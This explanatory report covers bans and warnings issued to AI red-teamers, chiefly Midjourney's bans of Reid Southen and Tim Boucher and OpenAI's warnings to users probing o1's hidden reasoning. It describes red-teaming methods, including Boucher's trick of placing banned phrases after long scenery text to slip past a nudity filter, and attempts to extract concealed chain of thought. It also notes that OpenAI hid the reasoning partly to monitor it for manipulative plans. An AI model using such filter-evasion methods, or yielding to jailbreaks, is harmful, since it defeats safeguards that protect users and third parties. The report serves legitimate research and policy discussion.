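# Account Bans and Warnings Issued to AI Researchers and Red-Teamers

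## How AI companies warn and ban users, and what counts as a documented case

The companies behind the most widely used AI systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Midjourney (an image generator), set rules for their users and enforce them by warning people or closing their accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, which doesn't break down the total by reason. AI companies have warned or banned some people who were testing the models for faults, including an artist who showed Midjourney copying films, users who asked OpenAI's o1 model about its reasoning, and undercover investigators working for the US government.

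A company's usage policy sets out what people may use its AI for, and its terms of service are the contract a user accepts on signing up. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaking the policy also breaks the contract, and the company can then close the account or sue. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to obey its usage policies and forbid them to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI may cut off anyone who it determines has breached either document, or whose use could harm the company or anyone else. Its contract for businesses and programmers contains the same ban on bypassing safeguards.

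Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find and report its flaws. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has permission to attack the organization it tests. Its meaning is looser in AI, and Longpre and colleagues apply it to outsiders who test released systems with or without the company's consent. One common technique is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and in 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney also ruled out much of this research. So an outsider who jailbreaks one of these models has probably broken the contract, even if the purpose was research.

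### Why a ban ends the research

A closed model runs only on its owner's computers, so a researcher needs an account to test it, either in a chat window or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Longpre and colleagues contrast this with older technologies such as search engines, which anyone can use without an account, and social media, where outsiders can read many posts. Only the person who prompts a model sees its answer, so the developer has much more control over who studies its product. A banned researcher cannot rerun the prompts that exposed a flaw or check whether the company has fixed it, and also loses access to the model for any other work that depended on it.

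Open-weight models are different because researchers can download them and test them on local machines. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much red-teaming used Meta's Llama 2, although Meta kept the right to withdraw permission to use even that model. But findings about Llama do not establish how ChatGPT or Midjourney behaves, and researchers want to test the systems that millions of people use.

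### From a flag to a notice

Enforcement usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists automated classifiers, which score prompts, outputs or account behaviour for signs of misuse, along with blocklists and tools that match files against known material. The company also acts on reports from other users. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the automated checks on ChatGPT cover users' prompts and uploads and the model's answers. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days to look for violations, and its *Abuse monitoring* describes a second, manual stage for projects that repeatedly look suspicious.

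It is harder to establish how often a person reviews a flag before the company acts on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, describes trained staff who assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. On its moderation page, OpenAI says only that its team "may review" flagged content. For its models with the strongest hacking abilities, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* allow the company to limit access before the review is finished.

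The mildest response is to withhold a single answer. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says the same about notices that a request is undergoing an extra check. A tester who receives refusals, even many in a row, has not yet been sanctioned.

A warning is the first real one. It tells the user that activity on the account may have broken the rules and that more of it may cost them access. As of November 2026, OpenAI gives three groups of reasons for warnings on its help page:

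- content that violates the usage policies, such as harassment or sexual content involving minors
- trying to get round the company's safeguards, including its safety filters and its limits on content
- abuse of the service itself, for example by spamming, phishing, mishandling API keys or using it in unusual ways that raise doubts about compliance

The second group describes much of what red-teamers do, and the page contains no exception for research. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, also mentioned exploiting vulnerabilities in the platform to generate disallowed content. A warning leaves the account open, but OpenAI says continued violations may lead to further restrictions or permanent closure.

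For programmers, the escalation from warning to ban can follow a set timetable. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a procedure, introduced with GPT-5, in which software sorts each request by risk. An organization that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the whole organization loses access to the model. OpenAI also blocks individual end users, currently for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic also counts activity across a customer's entire API account when deciding whether to issue a warning. A lab whose members share one account can therefore receive a warning based on their combined experiments.

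AI companies also use temporary measures that fall between a warning and a ban, which lasts unless the company reverses it. Anthropic may "throttle" or limit an account. OpenAI imposes a "temporary safety suspension", which restricts access for a set time, and treats it separately from closing an account. Google may email a Gemini API customer to ask what a project is for, then cap or pause the project's use of the API. It closes accounts permanently only as a last resort for serious violations.

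None of these companies commits to taking the steps in order. OpenAI says it typically responds in ChatGPT with a warning or a blocked answer, and bans users only for "egregious behavior". But once it determines that a user has committed a bannable offence, it aims to revoke access immediately. The companies also state different standards of proof. Anthropic may act if it suspects that a user may have violated its policy, while Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes notices, and restrictions for repeat violations, after Google confirms a breach.

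The last step is the notice, which may explain very little. OpenAI tells users to check the notice for the reason, but on its moderation page it says only that it "may notify" them with details and reasons. The emails vary in detail. One user of OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), reproduced a ban email that cited activity "not permitted under our policies" without identifying it. Another user, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, was given a category. That user, who recruits cybersecurity staff, blamed the ban on résumés pasted into ChatGPT. Both reports come from the users' own posts. When an email doesn't identify the activity, a tester has to guess which prompt caused the ban, and so does anyone who later reads the tester's report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept appeals.

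### How far a ban reaches

The narrowest ban applies to a single user of another company's product. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can attach an anonymous code to each of their users, and OpenAI can then block that code without affecting other users. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual code. If a company doesn't use these codes, OpenAI can temporarily suspend the entire organization's access after a series of suspicious hacking requests.

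Anthropic can also put a whole organization "on hold" while a member's own account remains in good standing. In April 2026 it cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 accounts, and sent an email that did not identify the rule or the conduct involved. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that access came back after 15 hours and that Anthropic had apparently flagged a legitimate user by mistake. At a university group or a small security firm, one member's experiments could stop everyone's work in the same way.

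Google's penalties can extend beyond its AI products. Google may restrict a person's entire Google account after repeated violations, and Google Cloud warns business customers that recurring or severe abuse may end their access to its cloud services.

Banned users can rarely get around a ban by opening a new account. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Anthropic treats evading a ban through a different account as a separate violation, which includes lending an account to someone it has banned. Longpre and colleagues describe blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses in connection with Midjourney, where repeated bans without refunds soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars. Reid Southen, the artist whose Midjourney bans the paper cites, is one of its authors, so the description comes from someone close to the events.

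### Why testing looks like misuse

A careful red-teamer can look just like an attacker in a company's logs, which hold prompts, answers and patterns of use. Both ask for forbidden material, rephrase when the model refuses, and keep going with whatever works. They differ in what they intend to do with the answers, which a classifier can at best infer. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and it expects its cybersecurity checks to flag some legitimate security research. Longpre and colleagues, who want companies to protect researchers' accounts, say the main difficulty is telling researchers from malicious actors, though they think the problem is tractable. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber vet applicants in advance, which gives the companies information that their logs lack. This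 helps people who apply and qualify, but not someone whose test depends on the company not knowing about it.

### What counts as a documented case

A documented case has a named or identifiable tester, a known provider, a dated action against the tester's access (a warning is enough) and a public record. Testers can be identifiable by a persistent online handle or an institution, but not by a description as vague as "a friend at a lab".

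These conditions exclude some incidents that very likely happened. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each cut off accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Their statement is good evidence that other cases exist beyond the public ones, but nobody can use it to check what any particular researcher did or what the company replied.

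The evidence for qualifying cases falls into three grades. The lowest is the tester's own account, typically a screenshot or the pasted text of an email. If genuine, it is fairly good evidence of what the notice said. It is much weaker evidence of why the company acted, since the tester chooses which prompts to show and may not know which one the company objected to. Press coverage that only repeats the tester's post belongs to the same grade.

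A company's confirmation is stronger evidence. It may be a statement to a journalist, a reply to the tester, or an admission of error when the company restores access. The company may still confirm that it acted without saying why, so a case can have firm evidence of the ban but only the tester's guess about what triggered it.

An official report ranks highest as evidence, and the only example is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the report records that their prompts triggered safeguards that included "suspending accounts". GAO had no motive to exaggerate in order to recover a subscription or impress a following. However, the report's summary labels the four systems A to D, so the high grade for the fact of the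 ban does not extend to the provider's identity, which is known only to be one of the four.

Security researchers who use a model to look for weaknesses in other software are a separate group from red-teamers, who test the model itself. They belong in the record because the same classifiers can flag them and because they, too, are trying to find flaws before criminals do. They are listed separately because a company that bans them is reacting to what they might do to someone else's systems, whereas banning a red-teamer for probing the company's own product raises the suspicion that it is silencing a critic.

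This report doesn't count ordinary customers as cases, even when the company was plainly wrong, so it excludes Belo and the recruiter. It also excludes malicious actors. A published finding or a report sent to the company helps show whether a tester acted in good faith when the only other evidence is the tester's word.

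## Midjourney's bans of people who published its copied and nude images

Midjourney generates images from written prompts, which its subscribers in late 2023 typed to a bot on the chat platform Discord. On December 21, the company released an early test version of its sixth model, v6, and over the next six weeks it banned two people who had published embarrassing results from it. Reid Southen had shown that v6 produced near-copies of film frames, and Tim Boucher had shown that it produced nudes, which Midjourney's rules forbid. Both men blamed the publicity for their bans, but both had also made images that the company's rules at least arguably restricted, so the reasons for the bans are less clear than either man suggested.

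### Reid Southen and the film frames

Southen is a concept artist who draws how a film should look before shooting starts, and he has worked on *The Hunger Games* and *The Matrix Resurrections*. ICON13's conference page *Reid Southen* dates his outspoken criticism of AI to 2022. He gave a full account of the bans in Luke Plunkett's 2025 interview, *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images*.

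Southen began testing Midjourney after someone on Twitter sent him a picture that another user had made by asking v6 for the Joker from the 2019 film. The Decoder's *Midjourney's v6 model draws close to copyright infringement with movie scene images* (2023) gives the prompt as "Joaquin Phoenix Joker movie, 2019, screens from movie, movie scene". The result differed from the real frame mainly in its lighting and colors. Southen laid one over the other to show how closely they matched, then opened an account and looked for more examples.

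He posted the Joker comparison on December 22, according to *Midjourney is Being Accused of Plagiarism (Again)* (Ada Blood, 2023), which reproduces several of his posts. He got close matches for *The Batman*, an *Avengers* film and *Black Widow*, even with Scarlett Johansson's name misspelled. When he asked for the original 1999 *Matrix*, v6 gave him an image that looked like the 2021 sequel, which he had worked on.

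Southen says Midjourney banned him within 12 hours. His posts are consistent with that timing, since by December 23 he was writing that he had been banned. He also reported being removed from Midjourney's Discord group and losing all the images he had made. Screenshots preserved most of the evidence. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, wrote the same day that Midjourney had "retaliated". He called Southen's experiment red-teaming.

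Marcus had contacted Southen almost as soon as the first posts appeared, and the two worked on v6 through the rest of December and into January. Southen needed new accounts for this work. In January 2024, the magazine IEEE Spectrum published their findings in a guest article, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. They wrote that Midjourney banned Southen again after he reported results from a new account. One passage could mean that he lost four accounts in all, but the total in the article's summary is three bans, and Southen gave the same number in 2025.

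Southen ran into blocks on cards and email addresses and got no refunds. Midjourney charged between $10 and $120 a month at the time, so three one-month subscriptions would have cost $30 to $360. Longpre and colleagues report that he lost hundreds of dollars, which implies that he chose one of the more expensive plans or paid for longer than a month.

All these facts about the bans come from Southen. He told them to Plunkett, posted them on X, and co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article. Longpre and colleagues' paper, which he also co-wrote, cites that article for the bans, so it adds no independent confirmation. His account is still fairly credible, because he announced the first ban publicly as it happened and has told much the same story since, and Midjourney has not publicly denied it.

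### What Marcus and Southen tested

Marcus and Southen tested whether the model could reproduce protected images at all, and then whether a user could receive one without asking for it.

They began with short prompts that named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*. Midjourney returned pictures nearly identical to well-known shots, and it reproduced the Simpsons just as easily. The results convinced them that the company had trained v6 on copyrighted material, though they could not tell whether it had a license. Midjourney could still easily reply that a person who asks for a frame from a film by name has chosen to copy it.

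So they took the names out of their prompts. When the prompts only described a character or a scene, v6 still produced the Mandalorian, Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and characters from video games. beSpacific's *We Asked A.I. to Create the Joker. It Generated a Copyrighted Image*, which excerpts a New York Times report on the experiments, adds that "popular movie screencap" produced Iron Man in a familiar pose and "videogame hedgehog" produced Sonic.

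Marcus and Southen eventually cut the prompt to the single word "screencap", plus the routine settings, and Midjourney returned images that closely resembled film frames. Southen told Plunkett that this word could produce images from dozens of different studios' properties. In two weeks, they found hundreds of recognizable characters.

The pictures show that copying happens but not how often. The same prompt can produce different images on different runs, and Marcus and Southen did not promise that others would get identical results. But Southen said that his prompts for *Dune* and the game *The Last of Us 2* returned almost the same composition every time, which he would normally expect only if a user had supplied the picture. The Decoder suggested that the cause was overfitting, in which a model trained too often on the same images may learn to reproduce them instead of learning general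 patterns.

Other people soon got similar results. The Decoder's reporter used the same style of prompt to make pictures closely resembling Gandalf in *The Lord of the Rings*, and Marcus noted that Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware had broadly replicated the findings. The evidence that v6 copied films is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why Midjourney banned the man who showed it.

Marcus and Southen also tested DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, through Microsoft's Bing. It too produced recognizable characters from prompts that didn't name them, including a whole set from the prompt "animated toys". They reported no ban over those tests.

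### The new sentence in Midjourney's terms

Just after the first ban, Southen noticed that Midjourney had changed its terms of service. He has said the company made the change in the middle of the night without telling users. According to Xfire's *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*, he also said the change came within 48 hours of his reports and the ban.

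Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online services' terms, documented the change independently of him. It summarized the change in a memo, *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*, and a copy in its *Memo copywriting* is dated December 23, 2023.

The new sentence forbids users to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and threatens legal action or a permanent ban. Until then, the terms had mentioned legal action only where users knowingly infringed and cost Midjourney money. That older clause, in which the company promised to "come find You and collect that money from You", attracted more attention because of its tone, and The Decoder mistook it for the new one. The change matters to testers because the new sentence covers an attempt, even one that causes no loss, and makes a ban one of the penalties.

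Longpre and colleagues, citing one of Southen's posts, describe the update as adding penalties for conducting this kind of research. That overstates the sentence, which doesn't mention research. Midjourney had just seen users extract film frames from its model, so it had an ordinary legal reason to tell them not to infringe, whether or not anyone was criticizing it. But the sentence has no exception for research, and it could well cover a tester who requests a film frame to prove that the model will produce it. Marcus and Southen thought it might discourage or even preclude red-teaming, and they were probably right about the effect, whatever the company intended.

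According to Southen, the first ban came before the change, so Midjourney could not have based it on the new sentence. Any rule it applied must have been an older one.

The sentence is still in Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), but the "come find You" clause is gone. The 2026 terms let the company ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason". They limit each user to one account and rule out a refund for the current subscription period. Disputes go to arbitration, and Midjourney limits its liability to a user to what that user paid over the previous 12 months.

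### Tim Boucher and the beach pictures

Boucher, who lives in Canada, has written more than a hundred short books illustrated with AI images. He once worked as a content moderator, blocking people who broke a platform's rules. In January 2024 he was making pictures for a story about a human confined to a re-education "resort" run by AIs.

Boucher's earliest account of what followed, *Nudes & Near Nudes in Midjourney v6 Alpha* (2024), is the most useful because he wrote it before he had a ban to contest. He says he started with a fairly innocuous prompt about a dystopian resort and, after a few tries, got a nude he had not requested. He then clicked "Variation (Strong)", which makes altered versions of a picture, and got more nudes.

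Boucher then looked for nudes on purpose. Midjourney blocked prompts that opened with phrases such as "sexy women in bikinis" but usually allowed them if the phrase came after a long description of the scenery. He guessed that the filter gave the most weight to a prompt's main subject. He avoided explicit words because he feared a ban. The alpha also had a second check, which cancelled a job if the finished image looked unsafe and showed a notice that the user's account status was unaffected. Boucher saw that notice "many, many times".

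On January 15 he described the method on his blog and posted 104 nudes and near-nudes on Medium, a publishing site. His work was useful red-teaming in that he had found a hole in a filter and worked out roughly how it behaved. His motives were more mixed than later coverage suggests. He admired many of the pictures and wrote that he hesitated to go public because he did not want Midjourney to close the loophole.

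Boucher did not report it to the company. In a later post, *Midjourney Banning AI Researchers*, he said that Midjourney's only email address was for billing, and that staff there had answered his earlier privacy questions and bug reports by sending him to the public Discord group, which had about 17 million members. In an older post, he described taking privacy complaints about Midjourney to several data protection authorities in the European Union after months without a reply from its staff.

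Nothing happened for two weeks. Then, with Boucher's help, the news site The Debrief covered the story, running its own tests of the model on January 31 and publishing an article on February 1. Less than 24 hours later, on February 2, Boucher found a moderation message on Discord that read "You have been blocked from accessing Midjourney". It linked to the general moderation guidelines but did not identify a rule or an image. He refused to click the message's "Acknowledge" button.

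Boucher says the notice gave him no way to appeal. He wrote to the billing address instead. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that he asked for a refund and for the images he had made for his books, which the terms said he owned. He also invoked Canadian privacy law to request the data Midjourney held on him and the reason for the ban. He had received no reply when the article appeared. A month later, Longpre and colleagues surveyed company policies and found evidence of an appeals process at Midjourney, though it may not have existed in February.

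The press mostly covered nudes that users had generated unintentionally. The Debrief wrote that Boucher had got the nudes by accident after entering "dystopian resort", and that its own tests produced them from the prompt "beach party" alone. Mikael Thalen then checked the claim with a new account for the Daily Dot article *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art*. "Beach party photos" and "scantily clad beach party photos" both passed the filters and returned several realistic images of women's naked breasts.

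Thalen's test confirmed Boucher's main finding, that a user could get nudes without asking for any, and showed that Midjourney still had not fixed the problem days after banning Boucher. Boucher wrote that he would have accepted the ban if the company had then repaired the filter.

### Earlier bans over pictures of politicians

Midjourney had already banned at least one person for pictures he presented as a warning about AI. Justin T. Brown, a video editor and satirist in Los Angeles, made realistic images of Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others cheating on their spouses. He called the series "AI will revolutionize the blackmail industry". According to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake 'Photos' of Cheating Politicians* (2023), the pictures took him a little over an hour. PetaPixel published its story on June 29, so the ban came before July, the month Thalen gives.

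Maggie Harrison Dupré also covered the ban in *Guy Banned by Midjourney for Generating Images of Politicians Cheating*, drawing on Brown's posts and his comments to PetaPixel. Brown said the series gained some attention on Reddit, moderators there removed it, and Midjourney banned him almost immediately afterward. Thalen writes that the company removed Brown for violating its policies. Brown said Midjourney had given him no direct reason, though some of his earlier prompts had triggered its filters without leading to a ban.

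Boucher also mentions the case of Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, who made fake pictures of Trump's arrest. But his single aside gives too little detail to establish what happened.

### Retaliation or enforcement

Southen told Xfire that other people were posting Midjourney's versions of famous characters too, but that the company "chose to ban me specifically because I was critical of them". Boucher presumed that The Debrief's article caused his ban. The timing supports both explanations. Southen lost his account within hours of his first posts. Boucher lost his within a day of the unflattering article, though his own blog post had caused no trouble in the two weeks before.

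When a ban comes soon after publicity, the publicity probably prompted it, but the timing doesn't show why. A news story may anger the company, or it may be how a moderator first learns that the account has broken the rules, and the ban would come just as quickly in either case.

Boucher admitted breaking Midjourney's guidelines, which told users to avoid nudity and a "fixation on naked breasts". Users who got a nude they didn't want were supposed to delete it, but Boucher collected his, made more and published 104. A moderator who opened his Medium page would have had grounds to ban him, whatever Boucher thought of the company.

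The two quiet weeks are also weaker evidence of retaliation than they seem. Boucher wrote that he had not planned to subscribe again that month and did so only to help The Debrief. The Debrief made its test images with his support two days before the ban. If any of those tests ran on his account, the new violations and the bad press came at about the same time, and nobody outside Midjourney can tell which led to the ban.

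Some evidence suggests that a person, not software, decided to ban Boucher. He had set off the automatic image check repeatedly, and each time he got a notice that his account was unaffected. The ban came in a moderator's message after the article appeared. Most likely, someone at Midjourney saw the coverage, looked up his account and applied a rule that the company had not applied to him before. Boucher could fairly call that selective enforcement, but it isn't the same as punishing him for criticism.

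It is less clear which rule Southen broke, if any. The clause in force when he started applied to users who knowingly infringed and cost Midjourney money. He certainly meant to reproduce film frames, and his first prompts named the films. But it is doubtful that posting the images beside the originals to make a critical point infringed anyone's copyright, since American law allows some copying for criticism and commentary as fair use. Midjourney's filters had also let the prompts through. Retaliation is therefore more plausible in his case than in Boucher's.

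The later bans add little evidence that Midjourney was reacting to Southen's findings. After the first ban, it could close each new account simply because he was not supposed to have one.

Comparing the banned users with people who made the same images but did not criticize the company would settle the matter. Southen says the people who did not criticize it kept their accounts. There were many of them, since users were sharing copied characters widely on X that week. But he could see only what they posted, not what Midjourney did to them afterwards, and no one seems to have checked.

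The company's own rules make the two explanations hard to separate. Well before these bans, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, defended keeping its list of forbidden words secret. In remarks published by TechYes, he said that almost nobody noticed the list unless they were trying to create drama, and that this broke a rule against using Midjourney's tools "to create drama". If moderators took that rule seriously, drawing attention to a fault could count as an offence, and a ban for it would be both enforcement and retaliation. The 2026 terms contain no such wording.

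It is also risky to attribute a motive to Midjourney as a whole. In May 2023, a moderator sent an offensive message to the user St. Pierre, who had joked about getting access to v6. PetaPixel's *Midjourney's 'Insane' Response to User's Joke About Access to v6* (2023) notes that nobody established who wrote it, and that Discord moderators may be employees or volunteers. One irritated moderator could have banned Southen or Boucher without consulting anyone. Still, Holz publicly apologized to St. Pierre and said he had changed the moderators' rules, but he is not known to have done anything similar for Southen or Boucher.

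### Midjourney's answer and the lawsuits that followed

Neither man has reported getting an account back. The Debrief and the Daily Dot asked Midjourney for comment on Boucher's findings and got no reply. Southen told Plunkett that the company never explained any of his bans. He said the closest thing to a response came months later, when Holz, instead of giving him a refund, offered him $100 to read books about an AI utopia.

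Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney sues Midjourney for recreating Disney characters* (2025), their complaint alleges that Midjourney never answered Universal's warning letter and sent Disney only a brief acknowledgment. Midjourney's silence toward Southen and Boucher may therefore reflect how it treats complaints in general, and is weak evidence of hostility to testers.

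Southen had hoped that the studios would notice his work. Plunkett found that their letters to Midjourney cite his report with Marcus several times, and the images feature prominently in the case. Georgetown Law lists "animated toys" and "popular movie screencap" among the prompts in the complaint. The bans therefore did little to keep the findings from spreading, but they stopped Southen from using his accounts to check what Midjourney changed afterwards.

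Warner Bros. has since brought its own claim. According to The Art Newspaper (2026), Midjourney asked in late June 2026 for a review of a ruling that the studios did not have to disclose their own use of AI. If Midjourney has internal messages about why it banned Southen, these lawsuits are probably the best chance for outsiders to read them.

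## OpenAI's warnings to users who asked about o1's hidden reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI started sending warnings to users over what they typed to its new model, o1, whereas Midjourney had banned Southen and Boucher after they published their findings. Some recipients had been trying to jailbreak o1. Others said they had only mentioned its reasoning, which OpenAI had decided not to show in full. None of the recipients named in the press is known to have lost access to the model, but over the next year some paying customers did, after their requests triggered what was probably the same filter.

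### What OpenAI hid and why

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. Both models wrote out a long train of reasoning before answering. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to split hard problems into simpler steps, correct its mistakes and change approach when it got stuck. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high school students, o1-preview solved about 45% of the problems with a single try at each, while GPT-4o, the company's previous flagship, solved about 9%.

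Users could not read o1's reasoning. ChatGPT showed them a summary, which Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, describes as heavily watered down and written by a second AI model. (Strawberry was o1's code name.) Programmers who used o1 through the API paid for the hidden text, as Simon Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

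OpenAI's main argument for hiding o1's reasoning was about safety. It hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the model writes its reasoning unaltered, so the company said it could not train the model to make the reasoning follow its policies or please users. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things OpenAI would not allow in an answer, and the company did not want to show them to the public.

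The launch post also lists "competitive advantage" among the factors OpenAI weighed in deciding to hide the reasoning, alongside user experience and monitoring, but doesn't elaborate. OpenAI was most likely worried about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. A competitor could probably learn more from o1's full reasoning than from its answers alone. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and said it was trying to make up for some of them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the reasoning in its answers.

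### The emails

People started trying to access the raw reasoning as soon as the models came out, according to an Ars Technica report that much of the later coverage follows. By September 13, the X user Thebes had written that she got "the scary letter" from OpenAI if she used the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt at all.

OpenAI warned users by email that it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards". The email told them to "halt this activity" and said that more violations might lead to "loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". Lodhi's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* identifies "GPT-4o with Reasoning" as OpenAI's internal name for o1, so the threat covered only that model. Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024) told readers they risked "a ban from ChatGPT", a broader penalty than the one in the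 wording that recipients posted.

Marco Figueroa works on Mozilla's bug bounty program, which pays people to report flaws. He received OpenAI's warning email after a series of jailbreaks. He wrote that he had been too absorbed in red-teaming to notice it until the next day, and that he was now "on the get banned list". He also wrote, "OpenAI, we are researching for good!"

The other people named by Lodhi blamed particular words. Like Thebes, Lukas Bogacz and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, said that using "reasoning trace" had got them flagged. Dyusha Gritsevskiy reported receiving an email after using the phrase "internal reasoning". Landymore adds that some users blamed the word "reasoning" alone.

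Goodside's notice appeared in the chat, not in an email. It came after he told o1-mini not to "tell me anything about your reasoning trace". Business Insider, which identifies him by job but not by name, describes the notice as a warning that he had violated the terms of service. None of the coverage mentions a threat to his access, so OpenAI may only have blocked the prompt.

All these reports come from the recipients' own posts and screenshots, and OpenAI did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment. But several people described much the same thing within days of the launch, so the emails were almost certainly genuine, though it is harder to establish what triggered them.

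### Trying to extract the reasoning and merely mentioning it

Figueroa was deliberately testing the model, but his case is weak evidence that OpenAI warned users for asking about hidden reasoning. He referred to "all my jailbreaks" without saying what he wanted them to produce, and the jailbreaks alone might have led to his warning even if OpenAI had shown users the full reasoning. He didn't deny the jailbreaks, but objected that OpenAI was treating research as misconduct.

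Thebes, Goodside and Gritsevskiy complained instead that the filter reacted to words regardless of what the user wanted. Goodside's prompt supports this best, because on its face it asked the model not to reveal its reasoning.

In the OpenAI developer forum thread *New reasoning models*, a member described asking o1-preview to host and play Wumpus World, a game from a well-known AI textbook, and to show its thought process before each move. ChatGPT flagged the prompt. GPT-4o mini accepted the same prompt, and o1-preview accepted it once the member removed the request for the thought process. The member reported only one run in each case, but another member said that direct questions about how o1 had reasoned failed on the API "over and over in any variation".

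This is good evidence that OpenAI blocked prompts asking o1 to explain itself, including harmless ones. There is no comparable evidence that a single mention was enough to trigger an email, and some recipients may have sent other prompts that OpenAI also counted. Most likely, a crude filter flagged prompts that named or asked for the reasoning, and OpenAI emailed people who had triggered it at least once, whether or not they were trying to extract anything.

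### Who lost access

Lodhi, Landymore and Business Insider do not report that anyone they describe lost access or appealed. The closest case to a ban in the first days involved a forum user who was building a browser game in which animals hunt each other and was not testing o1. The user received a message that the prompt might violate the usage policy, and then could not use the model for a week.

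The week-long block may have been an ordinary usage limit, as the user suspected. Subscribers could send o1-preview only 30 messages a week, and this user had been asking for thousands of lines of code. Another member guessed that the filter had flagged the hunting as violence. The user later wrote in *New reasoning models* that OpenAI staff "seemed to have taken a look at my convo and unbanned me". Someone in the thread, apparently the same person, also reported that a false flag had disappeared a day after they messaged support. That is the only successful complaint on record from those weeks, and it had no obvious connection with hidden reasoning.

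Programmers who used o1 through the API fared worse, apparently from around December 2024. In the forum thread *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, they reported an error that blocked their requests and linked to OpenAI's advice on prompting reasoning models. A member called momomq201 got the error with a prompt that told the model where to "supply your reasoning", and said the prompt came from that same advice page. After momomq201 tried several more times, OpenAI disabled the API service and emailed to say that someone in the organization was violating its policies. Posts from the following days describe a banned developer who still had money in the account and was waiting for a useful answer from support.

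Another developer said they had gone three years without trouble before OpenAI deactivated their account, shortly after they started using o1. When a member asked mustafaakben, who appears to be the same developer, whether the account had been restored, mustafaakben said it had, but that it "took weeks".

These developers were building products, so they don't count as banned testers. OpenAI also didn't tell them that they had asked about hidden reasoning. Other forum members inferred this from the link in the error and from phrases such as "supply your reasoning". But one member ran the prompt from the advice page in ChatGPT's o1-mini without being flagged, and others got the error after typing only "hi", which is evidence against that inference. In *O1 model error and no support from openai*, a user who had sent "hello" wrote that OpenAI's support staff admitted after several rounds of emails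 that the problem was theirs, then stopped replying. *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* lists that post under February 26, 2025.

Both explanations are probably right. The "hello" reports point to a fault affecting whole accounts, especially as one user found that a newly registered account worked normally. But the error does seem to have been meant for people seeking the hidden reasoning. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, later issued a notice that quoted the same error message verbatim as its example of a "chain-of-thought distillation violation". A customer reproduced the notice in a request for help, Powell (2025), *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*. Chain of thought is a model's step-by-step reasoning, so Microsoft was treating the prompts that triggered this error as possible attempts to copy that reasoning.

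OpenAI does not appear to have explained the trigger publicly or announced a change to it. Soon after o1 launched, one forum member wrote that its moderation settings were "a little sensitive" and "will be looked at", but nothing in the post identifies its author as an employee. In another thread, *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy*, a user complained that the false flags had gone on for a month without acknowledgment, although more than half a dozen employees had logged in to the forum that day.

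Developers could not easily check their own prompts. OpenAI advises them to screen content with its Moderation endpoint, which checks for material likely to break the company's policies. One developer ran the blocked prompts through it and it found no problem. Another asked whether a malicious user of an app could get the developer's whole account suspended by typing the wrong thing.

### The dispute over safety research

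In a passage quoted by Landymore, Willison objected to OpenAI hiding the reasoning. He wrote that interpretability and transparency were "everything to me" as someone who builds software on these models, and that concealing how a model had handled his prompt "feels like a big step backwards". Landymore argues that the policy also leaves OpenAI with more of the responsibility for making the model safe, which is a problem for red-teamers who want to find its faults from outside.

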